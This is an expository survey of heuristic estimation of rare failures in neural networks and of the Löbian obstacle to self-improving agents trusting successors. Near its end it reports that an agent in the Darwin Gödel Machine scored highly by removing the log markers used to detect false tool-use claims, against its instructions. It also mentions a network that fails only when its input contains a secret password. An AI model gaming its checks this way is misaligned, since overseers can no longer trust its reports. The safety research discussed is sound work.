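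## Estimates from arguments that fall short of proof

Dyson supported his conjecture about reversed powers of two with a calculation that treats their digits as random. The theories in the last section limit how a person's credences can relate to one another, but they don't explain why a calculation like his should affect anyone's confidence in the conjecture. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, ask whether such arguments could have exact rules, as proofs do. They wrote the paper at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that hopes to use arguments of this kind to predict how neural networks behave.

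### The presumption of independence

Suppose someone has estimates for P(A) and P(B) but knows nothing about how A and B are related. The *presumption of independence* is the rule that she should estimate P(A and B) as P(A) × P(B), and revise the estimate if an argument reveals a connection.

Twin primes, such as 11 and 13, are primes that differ by two. By the 1/ln N rule, a number near N is prime with probability 1/ln N, and so is the number two above it. If the two events are independent, both happen with probability 1/(ln N)². Adding these probabilities for every number up to a million gives about 6,250 twin pairs. But the events are connected, because if x is an odd prime then x + 2 is also odd, which doubles its chance of being prime. The known corrections together raise the estimate by about a third, to 8,250, and the actual count is 8,169. The estimate grows without limit as the range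 is extended, which supports the unproved conjecture that there are infinitely many twin primes.

The same multiplication predicts, with probability 1, that there are infinitely many pairs of primes x and x + 1. In fact 2 and 3 are the only such pair, because one of any two consecutive integers is even. Christiano and colleagues conclude that these probabilities account only for the chance that the primes happen to fall in an unusual way, and not for the possibility that somebody has overlooked a connection. A person's credence in the conclusion should therefore be less extreme than the calculated probability, as with Dyson's conjecture.

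### Is there another Fermat prime?

Some numbers of the form 2^m + 1 are prime, such as 5, 17 and 257. By the 1/ln N rule, the chance that 2^m + 1 is prime is about 1/(0.693m). These chances add up to infinity over all m, so the first estimate is infinitely many such primes.

One line of algebra shows that this is wrong. If m has an odd factor greater than 1, then 2^m + 1 is not prime. For example, 2^6 + 1 = 65 is divisible by 2^2 + 1 = 5. So 2^m + 1 can be prime only if m is a power of two, which leaves only the *Fermat numbers*, F_n = 2^(2^n) + 1. The first five, F_0 to F_4, are prime, and Pierre de Fermat believed that all the others were too. In 1732 Leonhard Euler found that 641 divides F_5. Mathematicians have since shown that every Fermat number from F_5 to F_32 is composite, but nobody knows whether F_33, which has about 2.6 billion digits, is prime.

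The expected number of primes from F_33 onwards takes two steps to estimate.

1. The natural logarithm of F_n is about 0.693 × 2^n, so F_33 is prime with probability 1/(0.693 × 2^33), or 1.7 × 10^-10. Each later Fermat number has half the chance of the one before, so the total is twice as large. This gives 3.4 × 10^-10, or about 3 in 10 billion.
2. Every prime factor of F_n is greater than 2^(n+2). A random large number has no prime factor below B with probability of about 0.56/ln B, whereas a large prime never has one. Learning that a number has no such factor therefore multiplies its chance of being prime by ln B/0.56. With B = 2^(n+2), the chance for F_n becomes about 1.78 × (n+2)/2^n. Adding this up from n = 33 gives 1.78 × 36/2^32, which is 1.5 × 10^-8, or about 1.5 in 100 million.

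The second step multiplies the estimate by 44. Past results don't contradict either figure. The expected number of primes among F_5 to F_32 is 0.09 by the first method and 0.9 by the second. Even by the second method, the chance of finding none is about a third.

Another true fact seems to change the estimate completely. Édouard Lucas proved that every prime factor of F_n has the form k × 2^(n+2) + 1. For example, F_5 is divisible by 641, which is 5 × 2^7 + 1. Only about one prime in 17 billion has the right form for F_33. If each of those primes p divided F_33 with the usual chance of 1/p, the chance that F_33 was composite would be about one in a billion. F_33 and all later Fermat numbers would almost certainly be prime. The same reasoning would have made F_5 about 99% likely to be prime, even though it is composite.

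It is a mistake to keep the usual chance of 1/p that p divides F_n when p has the right form, k·2^(n+2) + 1. For such a prime, 2^(2^n) can leave only 2k different remainders on division by p, and one of these makes p a factor of F_n. The chance is therefore about 1/(2k), which is 2^(n+1) times 1/p. Only about one prime in 2^(n+1) has the right form, so the higher chance for each prime and the smaller number of possible primes cancel out.

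| Facts taken into account | Expected number of primes from F_33 onwards |
| --- | --- |
| Density of primes | 3.4 × 10^-10 |
| No factor below 2^(n+2) | 1.5 × 10^-8 |
| Few primes have the right form to be factors | Infinite |
| Those primes are more likely than others to be factors | 1.5 × 10^-8 |

Kent Boklan and John Conway titled their 2017 article "Expect at most one billionth of a new Fermat prime!" Their limit is three times the estimate from density alone, but only a fifteenth of the estimate that allows for small factors. Heuristic estimates can disagree like this, unlike valid proofs, because each depends on which facts its author included. Even so, a new Fermat prime is very unlikely by all three figures.

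Finding a factor of F_33 would cut the estimate of 1.5 × 10^-8 by about half, and proving F_33 prime would raise it to just over 1. No later argument can change the conclusion that F_5 is composite, because F_5 equals 641 × 6,700,417.

Most revisions to such estimates are small. Christiano and colleagues work through Fermat's last theorem, which says that a^n + b^n = c^n has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. For fourth powers, they first estimate a 2.8% chance of a solution, and successive corrections change it to 2.3%, 1.4%, 1.7% and 2.2%. Checking more small cases then brings it close to zero. For cubes, however, the method gives a probability of 1 that a solution exists. That estimate falls to 0 after a much harder argument shows that any large solution must come from a smaller one, and that there are no small ones.

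### What an estimator should do

A *heuristic estimator* is a procedure that takes a mathematical quantity and a set of arguments, possibly short of proof, and returns a best estimate. It resembles a program that checks proofs, but it always returns a number, even with no arguments at all. It takes a set of arguments because one argument may correct another, and it doesn't look for arguments itself. In 2022 Christiano and colleagues asked for six properties:

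- The estimate of a constant is that constant.
- Estimates are linear, so the estimate of 2X + 3Y is twice the estimate of X plus three times the estimate of Y.
- The estimator respects proofs. Given a suitable version of a proof that X is at least 0, it never returns a negative estimate for X, whatever other arguments it receives.
- Irrelevant arguments don't change the estimate.
- Repeating or reordering arguments doesn't change it either.
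- If no argument connects X and Y, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates.

The fourth and sixth properties are informal, because nobody has defined exactly when an argument is irrelevant or when it connects two quantities.

An estimator that respects proofs can still be a bad one. Suppose it returns the midpoint of the best proven lower and upper limits for a quantity. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, defined by computations so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. The products AB, A(1−B), (1−A)B and (1−A)(1−B) all lie between 0 and 1, so each gets an estimate of 1/2. Linearity fails because these estimates add up to 2, while the products must add up to 1, since exactly one of them is 1. The presumption of independence would give each product an estimate of 1/4.

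Nobody knew of an estimator with all six properties in 2022, and ARC still treated one as hypothetical in its 2024 work. Estimation is difficult even for small logic circuits. The simplest method multiplies probabilities at every gate. In one circuit with three inputs, it estimates that the output is 1 with probability 30/64, but the true probability is 16/64. It overestimates because two of the gates share an input. A more elaborate method tracks the correlations identified in arguments, but often returns probability estimates below 0 or above 1.

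Individual heuristic arguments can still have value despite this objection, just as proofs did for the two thousand years before anyone wrote down complete formal rules for them. But without such rules, a person has to judge which connections matter, and a program can't check that judgement. This is a serious drawback if an AI system produces the arguments or if they concern a network with billions of parameters.

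### Errors that could have been predicted

A Bayesian reasoner can't expect new evidence to move her estimate in a particular direction, because if she did, she would already have moved it. *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) argues that a heuristic estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors either.

One example is the sum Y of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of 101 through 120. With no arguments about the digits, each has an expected value of 4.5, so the estimate is 20 × 4.5 = 90. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. After proofs of all twenty digits, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

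Write G(Y | Π) for the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π. *Iterated estimation* requires that, for any smaller set Π' contained in Π,

G(G(Y | Π) | Π') = G(Y | Π').

The current estimate of Y must equal the current prediction of what that estimate will be after more arguments. Suppose an estimator added an extra point to the sum whenever it received a proof. Before the first proof, it would estimate the sum at 90 but predict that its next estimate would be 91. If 91 is the better figure, it should return 91 already, and if 90 is better, it should not add the extra point.

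An estimator can pass this test and still make predictable errors. Suppose it moves only half as far as it should when it receives a proof of a digit, so that if the first digit is d it returns 90 + (d − 4.5)/2. Averaged over the ten possible digits, this is still 90. But the estimate is 2.25 too low when d is 9 and 2.25 too high when d is 0, so anyone who knows d can correct it. *Error orthogonality* rules this out. It requires that

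G((Y − G(Y | Π)) × G(X | Π1) | Π2) = 0

for any other quantity X and any sets Π1 and Π2 contained in Π. In the example, X is the first digit, Π and Π1 contain the proof of it, and Π2 is empty. The left side comes to about 4.1, not 0. Whenever it isn't 0, adding some multiple of the estimate of X would improve the estimate of Y.

These conditions are hard to use in a search for a good estimator. A program could recognise questions about its own estimates and return its current estimate, which would satisfy iterated estimation "by fiat" without improving the program in any other way. Christiano and colleagues therefore tried requiring the errors to average out over a family of problems, much as MacFie scores credences. For one family, they proved that calculating a suitable linear estimator is at least as hard as counting the solutions to an NP problem. For another, the estimator sometimes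 returned negative values for quantities that had to be positive. They concluded that this approach was unlikely to succeed.

### True arguments that mislead

An argument can be valid and still make an estimate worse. Suppose A, B and C are each either +1 or −1, and the estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A is +1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, the sum is −1, so the proof has increased the error from 1 to 2.

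Even an honest search will sometimes turn up misleading arguments by chance. Someone who looks for them can usually find them, just as an adversary can mislead a Bayesian reasoner with selected proofs. In the Fermat example, the argument misled by mentioning how rare the possible factors are and leaving out how likely each one is to divide the number.

Christiano and colleagues hope for an estimator whose estimate, once it has taken in a sufficiently good argument, stays close to the same value whatever other arguments anyone adds. They don't require every added argument to improve the estimate. For twin primes, they hope that some formal version of the usual argument would be good enough. For Fermat primes, such an argument would presumably have to include both facts about the factors. A good argument would limit how far a dishonest advocate could move the estimate, but only after somebody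 had found it. Christiano and colleagues also believe that any fully precise estimator available in 2022 would have accepted some spurious arguments.

### Failures too rare to sample

A million random tests will almost certainly find no failures whether an AI system fails on one input in a billion or one in 10^20. The difference matters if the system answers billions of questions, or if attackers search for inputs that make it fail. A proof that the system never fails may be too hard to find, or may not exist because the system sometimes fails. ARC would like to estimate the failure rate from the network's weights.

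Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested several methods on three small language models with one, two and four layers. They replaced the harmful failure with a simpler event, in which the model's top choice for the next token is one particular token. The inputs were random strings of eight kinds, such as hexadecimal characters or Spanish words. For each model and kind of input they chose 256 tokens with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. They measured these probabilities by running the model about 4.3 billion times, but allowed each method the equivalent of only about 65,000 runs. (The reference values are rough at the bottom of the range, where even 4.3 billion runs would produce the token only about four times.)

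Two of the methods used *importance sampling*. They drew inputs from a distribution that made the token more common, then corrected for this by weighting each input. An input that was 1,000 times more common than in the original distribution counted for a thousandth as much.

Another method applied the presumption of independence to the model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. It split each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts, then combined every first part with every second part as if they were independent, so about 65,000 recorded activations gave more than four billion artificial ones. Since the method doesn't require finding an input that produces the token, it might still work when no search could find one.

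Both kinds of method did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. The comparison gave the methods an advantage, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens, which someone testing a real system wouldn't have.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) used the same models and inputs without this adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. The independence method never did, but its estimates were too high, especially for the rarest tokens. One likely reason is that uncorrelated parts can still be related in other ways. Their own method splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be split into six steps that each have a one-in-ten chance. This method was less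 biased, but its errors varied more from token to token.

Which method did better depended on how errors were scored. Wu and Hilton's main score gives a penalty of 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and only 1.4 for one ten times too high. On that score, the independence method beat Parulekar and Liu's because it tended to overestimate. When errors in both directions counted equally on a logarithmic scale, Parulekar and Liu's method did better for all three models. Someone who needs a premise for a safety argument may reasonably prefer an overestimate.

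These experiments are still far from real failures. They cover one token at a time, while a dangerous plan might take thousands of tokens and many actions. Wu and Hilton also chose the tokens of each input independently, whereas the tokens in ordinary text depend on one another.

There is a theoretical reason not to rely on importance sampling. A network could compute SHA-256, a standard function that turns any input into 256 scrambled bits. Nobody can find an input that produces a particular output in any practical amount of time, so importance sampling would estimate that output's probability as zero. If the output bits behave like independent coin tosses, the probability is about 2^-256.

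### Estimates without running the network

In 2025 ARC researchers conjectured that for any procedure that estimates a quantity, including random sampling, some "mechanistic" procedure does at least as well by analysing how the computation works. The mechanistic procedure may need information about how the network's weights came about, such as a record of its training. *Low probability estimation*, a summary of a talk on this work, calls the version about random sampling the "matching sampling principle".

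The best evidence so far comes from networks with random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for estimating the average output of simple layered networks whose inputs follow a bell curve. The usual method is to run the network on many random inputs and average the results. The algorithm instead starts with the distribution of the inputs and calculates how the averages, the correlations and some higher-order statistics called *cumulants* change from layer to layer. Beyond a chosen order, it ignores relationships among the activations unless they are large, which is a form of the presumption of independence.

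They proved that for a fixed number of layers and sufficiently precise estimates, the algorithm can be as accurate as sampling while using about n times less computation, where n is the number of units in each layer. The proof covers only polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used the more common ReLU function. With 256 units per layer, the best versions outperformed sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for two hidden layers and between 10 and 100 for four. With eight hidden layers, the version that tracked the most statistics did worse than sampling.

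The algorithm did particularly well on rare events. Wu and colleagues used it to estimate how often a unit's value would exceed a high threshold, with about as much computation as 5,695 random samples would take. Its typical error was below 30% even for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, which a sample of that size would usually miss. They hope eventually to train networks against such estimates, so that a network could learn to avoid a dangerous failure that never occurred in training. This worked in a first test on small networks, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

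A random network is the easiest case for the presumption of independence because nobody chose its weights to work together, whereas training adjusts weights so that they do. Suppose a network behaves badly only when its input contains a secret password. An estimator that treats the weights as random may give a tiny failure rate, and the estimate will stay wrong until someone supplies an argument describing the mechanism that recognises the password. Wu and colleagues expect that estimates for trained networks will need information about the training process.

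The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is also still working on random networks. Its *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better algorithms for these networks. According to AIcrowd, which runs the contest with ARC, existing methods break down as networks get deeper, and the ultimate goal is to develop methods for trained networks.

Progress in explaining trained networks has been much slower. 4o4 AI's *AlgZoo* reports that the largest model ARC's team believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters, while the largest language models have trillions. In *Returning to ARC*, the centre's executive director writes that nobody can predict from analysing the network how often GPT-5.6 will solve simple random mathematics problems, so the only way to find out is to run it.

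The director thinks trained networks very likely have explanations from which their behaviour could be estimated, but that finding these explanations is more likely than not to be much harder than training the networks. Overall, the director gives ARC about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers' work obsolete.

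## Trusting one's own future reasoning and a successor's

Much like researchers who study large networks, an AI system that designs a better reasoner than itself can't work out its successor's decisions in advance and can only judge the method behind them. In a 2015 report on this problem, known as Vingean reflection, MIRI argued that an agent must reason reliably about its future versions if repeated self-improvement is to leave it aligned with human interests.

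An agent might adopt what looks like the safest standard and refuse to do anything, including switching on a successor, until it has proved that the result is safe. A theorem of mathematical logic would then prevent it, in general, from approving a successor that follows the same rule.

### Löb's theorem

Take Peano arithmetic (PA) and any sentence P in its language, and write □P for "PA proves P". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved the following:

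If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

Anyone who trusts PA accepts □P → P for every sentence P, since it means that P is true if PA proves it. But PA can prove □P → P only when it can prove P. If P is "0 = 1", for example, □P → P amounts to the claim that PA is consistent. So PA can prove its own consistency only if it can prove 0 = 1, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

Löb's proof uses a self-referring sentence L, which PA can prove equivalent to "if PA proves L, then P".

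1. Suppose PA proves L. A proof is something PA can verify by calculation, so PA also proves □L. L and □L together give P. PA is strong enough to prove that this always happens, so it proves □L → □P.
2. By assumption, PA proves □P → P. So it proves □L → P.
3. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so PA proves L.
4. PA therefore proves □L as well, and with step 2 it proves P.

### An agent that acts only on proof

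Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, studied agents that approve building agents very similar to themselves, so that the design repeats like a tile. The most direct way to build such an agent runs into a difficulty they named the *Löbian obstacle*.

Suppose an agent looks after a company's files and deletes a file only if it has a proof in PA that another copy will remain. (PA can express claims about programs as claims about numbers.) The agent has designed a faster successor that follows the same rule. Before switching the successor on, the agent needs a proof that it will never delete the last copy of a file.

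1. The agent reads the successor's code and proves "if the successor does b, then PA proves that b is safe".
2. It needs to prove "if the successor does b, then b is safe".
3. The missing link is "if PA proves that b is safe, then b is safe".
4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves the missing link only if it also proves that b is safe.

The agent would therefore have to prove in advance that each deletion is safe, which is the work it designed the successor to do. It also can't adopt an axiom saying that whatever its own system proves is true. A system that contained "if this system proves P, then P" for every P would, by Löb's theorem, prove every sentence, including 0 = 1.

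The obstacle blocks only this general argument, so the agent could still approve a successor that has no delete command, or one that provably gives the same answers as the agent faster.

A participant in the forum discussion *AI reflection problem* considers an agent that assumes its own consistency and does whatever is safe on that assumption. The agent can copy its theorem prover, but it can't justify copying the decision rule that lets it use the assumption, because the successor would then also act on proofs that rely on the assumption. To trust those proofs, the agent would need to know that PA is still consistent with "PA is consistent" added as an axiom, which is a stronger claim than the one it assumed.

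The problem remains for real computers, which can't search through proofs of unlimited length. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) proves a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited memory and speed. The theorem can also help programs cooperate. Suppose two programs play a game in which each could gain by cheating, and each cooperates if it finds a short enough proof that the other will. Their code implies that if there is a short proof that both cooperate, then both do. This is the condition in Löb's theorem, with "both cooperate" as P. So such a proof exists, and programs with enough computing time find it and cooperate.

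### Ever weaker systems

An agent can trust a successor that uses a weaker formal system than its own. Let PA₀ be Peano arithmetic. Let PA₁ be PA₀ with an extra axiom "if PA₀ proves P, then P" for every sentence P, and build PA₂ from PA₁ in the same way. An agent that uses PA₂ can then approve a successor that uses PA₁, because it can infer P from the fact that PA₁ proves P. That successor can approve one that uses PA₀ for the same reason.

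The drawback is that the chain of successors must end. An agent that starts with PA₁₀₀ can approve at most 100 successors in a row, so if it replaces itself every day, it can approve no more after 100 days. Its designers can start with a larger number, or even with a system that lets the agent choose any whole number for its first successor, but the chain will still end. Each successor is also mathematically weaker than the last, even though it was built to be a better reasoner.

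An agent that trusts its future self too easily goes wrong in another way. *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) calls this the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose an agent has to press a button, but can do so on any day. It accepts anything its future self proves, and it waits whenever it can prove that it will press the button later.

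1. Tomorrow the agent will either press the button or wait.
2. If it waits, it will have a proof that it presses the button on a later day.
3. It trusts that proof, so it concludes in either case that it will press the button after today.
4. It therefore waits today.

Suppose an agent needs to press a button once, on any day, and puts it off today because it trusts its future self to press it. The same reasoning works every day, so the agent never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares show that simple designs in their model either make this mistake or can't justify even obviously safe changes to themselves.

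### Credences about one's own credences

Perhaps an agent should approve a successor when it is, say, 99.9% confident, rather than certain, that the successor is safe. To do this, it needs credences about its own credences and the successor's, which lead to a probabilistic version of the liar paradox.

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a post about Paul Christiano's approach to the obstacle, gives the example "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%." A coherent agent that knows its own credences exactly cannot give this statement any credence. If it gives the statement less than 30%, it knows that the statement is true and should give it 100%. If it gives the statement 30% or more, it knows that the statement is false and should give it 0%.

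Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb (2022), in *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability*, derive a contradiction from a few assumptions about an agent's credences. They combine axioms for probability with a rule that the agent gives credence 1 to whatever it proves, and a principle of self-knowledge that an agent whose credence in a sentence is 1 is certain that it is 1. The contradiction uses a sentence S that is equivalent to "my credence in S is below 1".

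1. Suppose the agent's credence in S is 1. By the principle, it is certain of this, and so certain that S is false. But its credences in S and "not S" can't both be 1.
2. So its credence in S is below 1, which makes S true. The agent has now proved S.
3. Whatever it proves gets credence 1, so its credence in S is 1. This contradicts step 2.

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle in 1984 that looks like what an agent needs in order to trust its future self:

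P_today(A, given that P_tomorrow(A) = x) = x.

So if the agent learned that it would be 80% confident of A tomorrow, it should be 80% confident of A today. Cieśliński and colleagues prove that their axioms contradict the version of this principle in which both credences are today's. If the agent's credences don't change overnight, the original version fails too. These results apply when the principle is an axiom that the agent can reason from. They don't rule out an agent that satisfies such a principle without being able to prove it.

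A simpler objection to van Fraassen's principle, which Cieśliński and colleagues repeat, is that someone who expects to take a drug that will convince her she can fly shouldn't believe it now. An agent has the same reason not to trust a successor if a mistake in the redesign might have damaged the successor's reasoning.

### Knowing one's credences almost exactly

Christiano's solution lets the agent know its credences to any degree of accuracy but never exactly. He worked it out at a workshop with Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem that a language like arithmetic can't define its own truth.

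Write P(A) for the agent's actual credence in A, and P('A') for the expression that refers to this credence in the agent's own language. The *reflection principle* is that for any numbers a and b,

if a < P(A) < b, then P(a < P('A') < b) = 1.

If the agent's credence in A is 0.3, the agent is certain that this credence lies between 0.2999 and 0.3001, or within any narrower range around 0.3, but it doesn't have to be certain that the credence is exactly 0.3. Conversely, if the agent gives any credence above zero to the claim that its credence in A is at least a and at most b, then its credence in A is within those limits.

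The liar sentence now has a stable credence of exactly 30%. The agent is about 30% confident that its credence is very slightly below 30%, which would make the sentence true.

Christiano and his co-authors proved that a coherent assignment of credences with this property exists. For each coherent assignment P, they considered the set of all coherent assignments that give credence 1 to the correct ranges for P. An assignment that belongs to its own set gives credence 1 to the correct ranges for itself, as the principle requires. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such assignment exists.

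The proof gives no algorithm for finding such an assignment, and no program could compute one, because no program can be fully coherent about arithmetic.

Readers of the draft pointed out that the main theorem, as stated, covered only sentences that don't mention credences, which made it trivial. Christiano replied that the proof covered the other sentences too and that the formula was missing a single mark.

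Another reader showed that the principle doesn't guarantee good decisions. Let G be equivalent to "my credence in G is below 10%", so that the agent's credence in G is 10%. Ticket A pays $10 if G is false, so it is worth $9, and ticket B always pays $5. Under one assignment of credences that satisfies the principle, the agent is certain that it will take B, but its credence in G is above 50% conditional on the almost impossible case that it takes A. If the agent compares the tickets by these conditional credences, it values A at less than $5 and takes B, as it predicted.

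Christiano's approach does avoid the direct counterpart of Löb's theorem. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing this. The counterpart would be that if a system proves "if my credence in Q is at least 90%, then Q", it also proves Q. A simple example shows that this is false:

1. Let Q be "0 = 1". The system proves "not Q", so it can prove that its credence in "not Q" is above 99%.
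2. It knows that its credences in Q and "not Q" add up to 1, so it proves that its credence in Q is below 1%.
3. "My credence in Q is at least 90%" is therefore provably false, and a false statement implies anything. So the system proves "if my credence in Q is at least 90%, then Q".
4. But the system doesn't prove 0 = 1.

Löb's argument fails here because it relies on exact self-knowledge. If PA proves L, PA also proves that it proves L. But a system whose credence in L is exactly 90% can be certain only that its credence is above some figure below 90%, such as 89.99%. The gap can be arbitrarily small, but the argument works only if it is zero.

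The example removes one reason why an agent couldn't trust its successor, but it doesn't show that any agent can. The system trusts its high credence in "0 = 1" only because it knows it will never have that credence. Demski and colleagues point out that Armstrong gave no positive result. They sketch some positive results for agents that choose the action with the highest expected value.

### What a logical inductor learns about itself

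Unlike Christiano's assignment, a *logical inductor* is computable. It is a sequence of credences, revised every day, that serve as prices. A credence of 0.3 means that anyone can buy or sell, for 30 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the sentence is true. No efficiently computable betting strategy that risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits at these prices. Garrabrant's group proved that such a sequence comes to know its own credences. Let P_n be its credences on day n, and let A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on be sentences that a program can write out efficiently. For any limits a and b that the inductor can compute:

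- If P_n(A_n) is between a and b by more than a small margin, then P_n("a < P_n(A_n) < b") is close to 1.
- If P_n(A_n) is outside those limits by more than the margin, the same credence is close to 0.

Both the margin and the error shrink to zero as n grows.

The liar sentences cause no contradiction. For each day n, let S_n be equivalent to "P_n(S_n) < 0.3". Traders could profit by buying S_n if its price were often well below 30 cents, since it would be true and pay a dollar, or by selling it if its price were often well above 30 cents, since it would be false. The credences P_n(S_n) therefore converge to 0.3.

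They also proved theorems about trust in later credences. If f(n) is some later day, then in the long run

P_n(A_n) ≈ the expected value, on day n, of P_f(n)(A_n).

So if the inductor thinks its later credence is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.3, its credence today should be about 0.6. The *self-trust* theorem is roughly that

P_n(A_n, given that P_f(n)(A_n) > p) is at least about p.

The inductor is at least about 90% confident of a claim on the assumption that it will later be more than 90% confident of it. This resembles van Fraassen's principle but avoids the contradiction, because the exact theorem replaces a sharp condition such as "above 90%" with one that takes effect gradually just above that threshold.

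A logical inductor also doesn't need progressively weaker systems. If it starts from PA, it becomes almost certain on day n that no proof in PA with f(n) or fewer symbols reaches a contradiction. This holds for any computable function f, however fast it grows. The same holds for proofs in standard set theory, a stronger system than PA, provided that set theory is consistent. But the inductor never becomes certain that no PA proof of any length reaches a contradiction.

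These guarantees hold only in the long run. Someone could replace all the credences on day 23 with zeros, and the sequence would still be a logical inductor. The theorems therefore give no assurance to an agent that has to decide on day 23 whether to switch on a successor. They also cover only the same inductor with more time to think, but a redesigned successor may be a different program.

### A billion changes

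Some researchers think that credences, however well founded, wouldn't be reliable enough for repeated self-modification. A person whose brain was simulated on a computer might edit her own mind a billion times. If each edit independently had a one-in-a-million chance of a serious error, she should expect about 1,000 errors, and the chance of none would be about 1 in 10^434. To keep the total risk near 1%, she would need to reduce the risk of each edit to about 1 in 100 billion. In an online debate about the obstacle, one defender of this work said that formally verified proofs were the only way he knew to be that confident in most of the changes.

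The calculation assumes the errors are independent. In practice she would probably check every edit with the same method, so one flaw could affect them all. Suppose there is a one-in-a-million chance that the method is worthless and every edit is bad, and otherwise every edit is good. The expected number of bad edits is still 1,000, but the chance of any bad edit is only one in a million.

Let s be the chance of a flaw in the shared method, and q the chance of a separate error in each edit. The chance of at least one bad edit among N is 1 − (1 − s)(1 − q)^N, which is close to s + Nq when s and Nq are both small.

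| Chance of a shared flaw | Chance of a separate error in each edit | Chance of at least one bad edit in a billion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 in a million | Almost 100% |
| 0 | 1 in 100 billion | 1% |
| 1 in a million | 0 | 1 in a million |
| 5% | 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |

The last row shows roughly what formal proof might achieve. A proof checker can make separate errors extremely rare, but a wrong formal definition of "safe" would affect every edit. The shared-error reply therefore weakens the case that only proof can make many edits safe. It also means that proof can't reduce the total risk below the risk of a wrong definition.

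If she makes 1,000 large edits instead of a billion, each can carry a risk of 1 in 100,000 and the total risk will still be near 1%. She can also undo many errors, as long as they don't damage her ability to notice them.

### Whether the obstacle matters for real systems

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff start from the rule that developers must require a proof of safety with every proposed change, and show that this rule would reject almost any successor that makes its own decisions by proof. Critics nevertheless often propose the same rule as a reply to the Löbian obstacle. They sometimes think the worry is only that the rule would reject some safe changes.

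Others propose that an agent should approve any successor that uses the same rule, without proving that the successor's actions are safe. A designer could program this exception, but the agent would never establish that its successors are safe. It also couldn't adopt a better proof system, because the exception covers only copies of the current one.

A stronger objection is that AI systems don't act only on proofs, so a theorem about agents that do may have little relevance to them. An AI system able to redesign itself might also solve any remaining problem better than people can. Defenders answer that a system good at improving itself won't necessarily be good at keeping the same goals. Nick Bostrom has used the term "competence gap" for the possibility that an AI could improve itself before it can do so as safely as its designers would want.

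A commenter on *seeking collaborators*, an Alignment Forum post about research on tiling agents, takes a middle position. He thinks the obstacle matters for AI systems that improve themselves to superintelligence, but he would prefer research that assumes a fixed learning algorithm. What the algorithm learns could become very capable, but the system would never rewrite the algorithm. Keeping the algorithm fixed might make useful properties easier to prove, and it would avoid most of the self-reference. This approach would help only if developers followed it, and they have a commercial reason to let AI systems improve the algorithm.

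The obstacle seems to rule out one design, an agent that requires a general proof that its successor's reasoning is sound. Nobody is close to deploying such an agent. For systems that rely on other evidence, the practical question is how good that evidence is.

### Proofs and test scores

Schmidhuber (2009) describes a *Gödel machine*, a program that can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs. It starts with some ordinary way of choosing actions while it searches for a proof that a particular rewrite would give a higher expected reward than continuing to search. When it finds such a proof, it makes the rewrite.

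The proof has to start from axioms that describe the machine's hardware, its code and its surroundings. A proof is feasible for a simple change, such as replacing a sorting routine with a faster one that always gives the same output. Proving that a change will help in the real world, where nobody has a complete set of axioms, is far harder. Löb's theorem also seems likely to be an obstacle when the benefit of a rewrite depends on the machine's later proofs being sound.

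In 2025 Jenny Zhang and colleagues replaced the proofs with tests in a system called the Darwin Gödel Machine. A language model edits the code of a coding agent, the program that gives the model its tools and instructions. The system tests each new agent on programming tasks and keeps it in an archive if it works. Any agent in the archive can be modified to make later ones. The underlying language model stayed the same, but the best agent's score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on a second benchmark, Polyglot.

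A high score doesn't show that an agent is a good starting point for further changes. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2026), Wang, Piękos and colleagues found only a weak correlation between the scores that earlier systems used to choose which agents to modify and how much those agents' descendants improved. Their system judges an agent by its descendants' results. On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, it reached 56.7%, compared with 53.3% for the Darwin Gödel Machine and 50% for SICA, which ran into repeated errors after using 45% of its budget.

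The new system's lead over the Darwin Gödel Machine is only two tasks out of 60, which could easily be luck. Its 2.38-fold reduction in processor hours is more impressive. Wang and colleagues' finding about scores matters more for trust in successors, because a developer who approves a change based on the new agent's score has tested that agent but learned little about the agents it will produce.

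Testing also can't show that error rates are as low as a billion independent changes would require. If a new agent passes 200 independent tests without a harmful action, its true rate of harmful actions could still be as high as about 1.5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100 billion would take about 300 billion such tests.

An agent may also learn to defeat the test. Zhang and colleagues tried to use their system to stop agents from falsely claiming to have run tools. They detected these claims using special markers in the agents' logs. One agent got a high score by removing the markers, although its instructions forbade this. A proof could help with a narrow problem like this. "This program can't alter the markers" is a claim about the code alone, so an overseer can try to prove it without first proving that the agent's later reasoning is sound.

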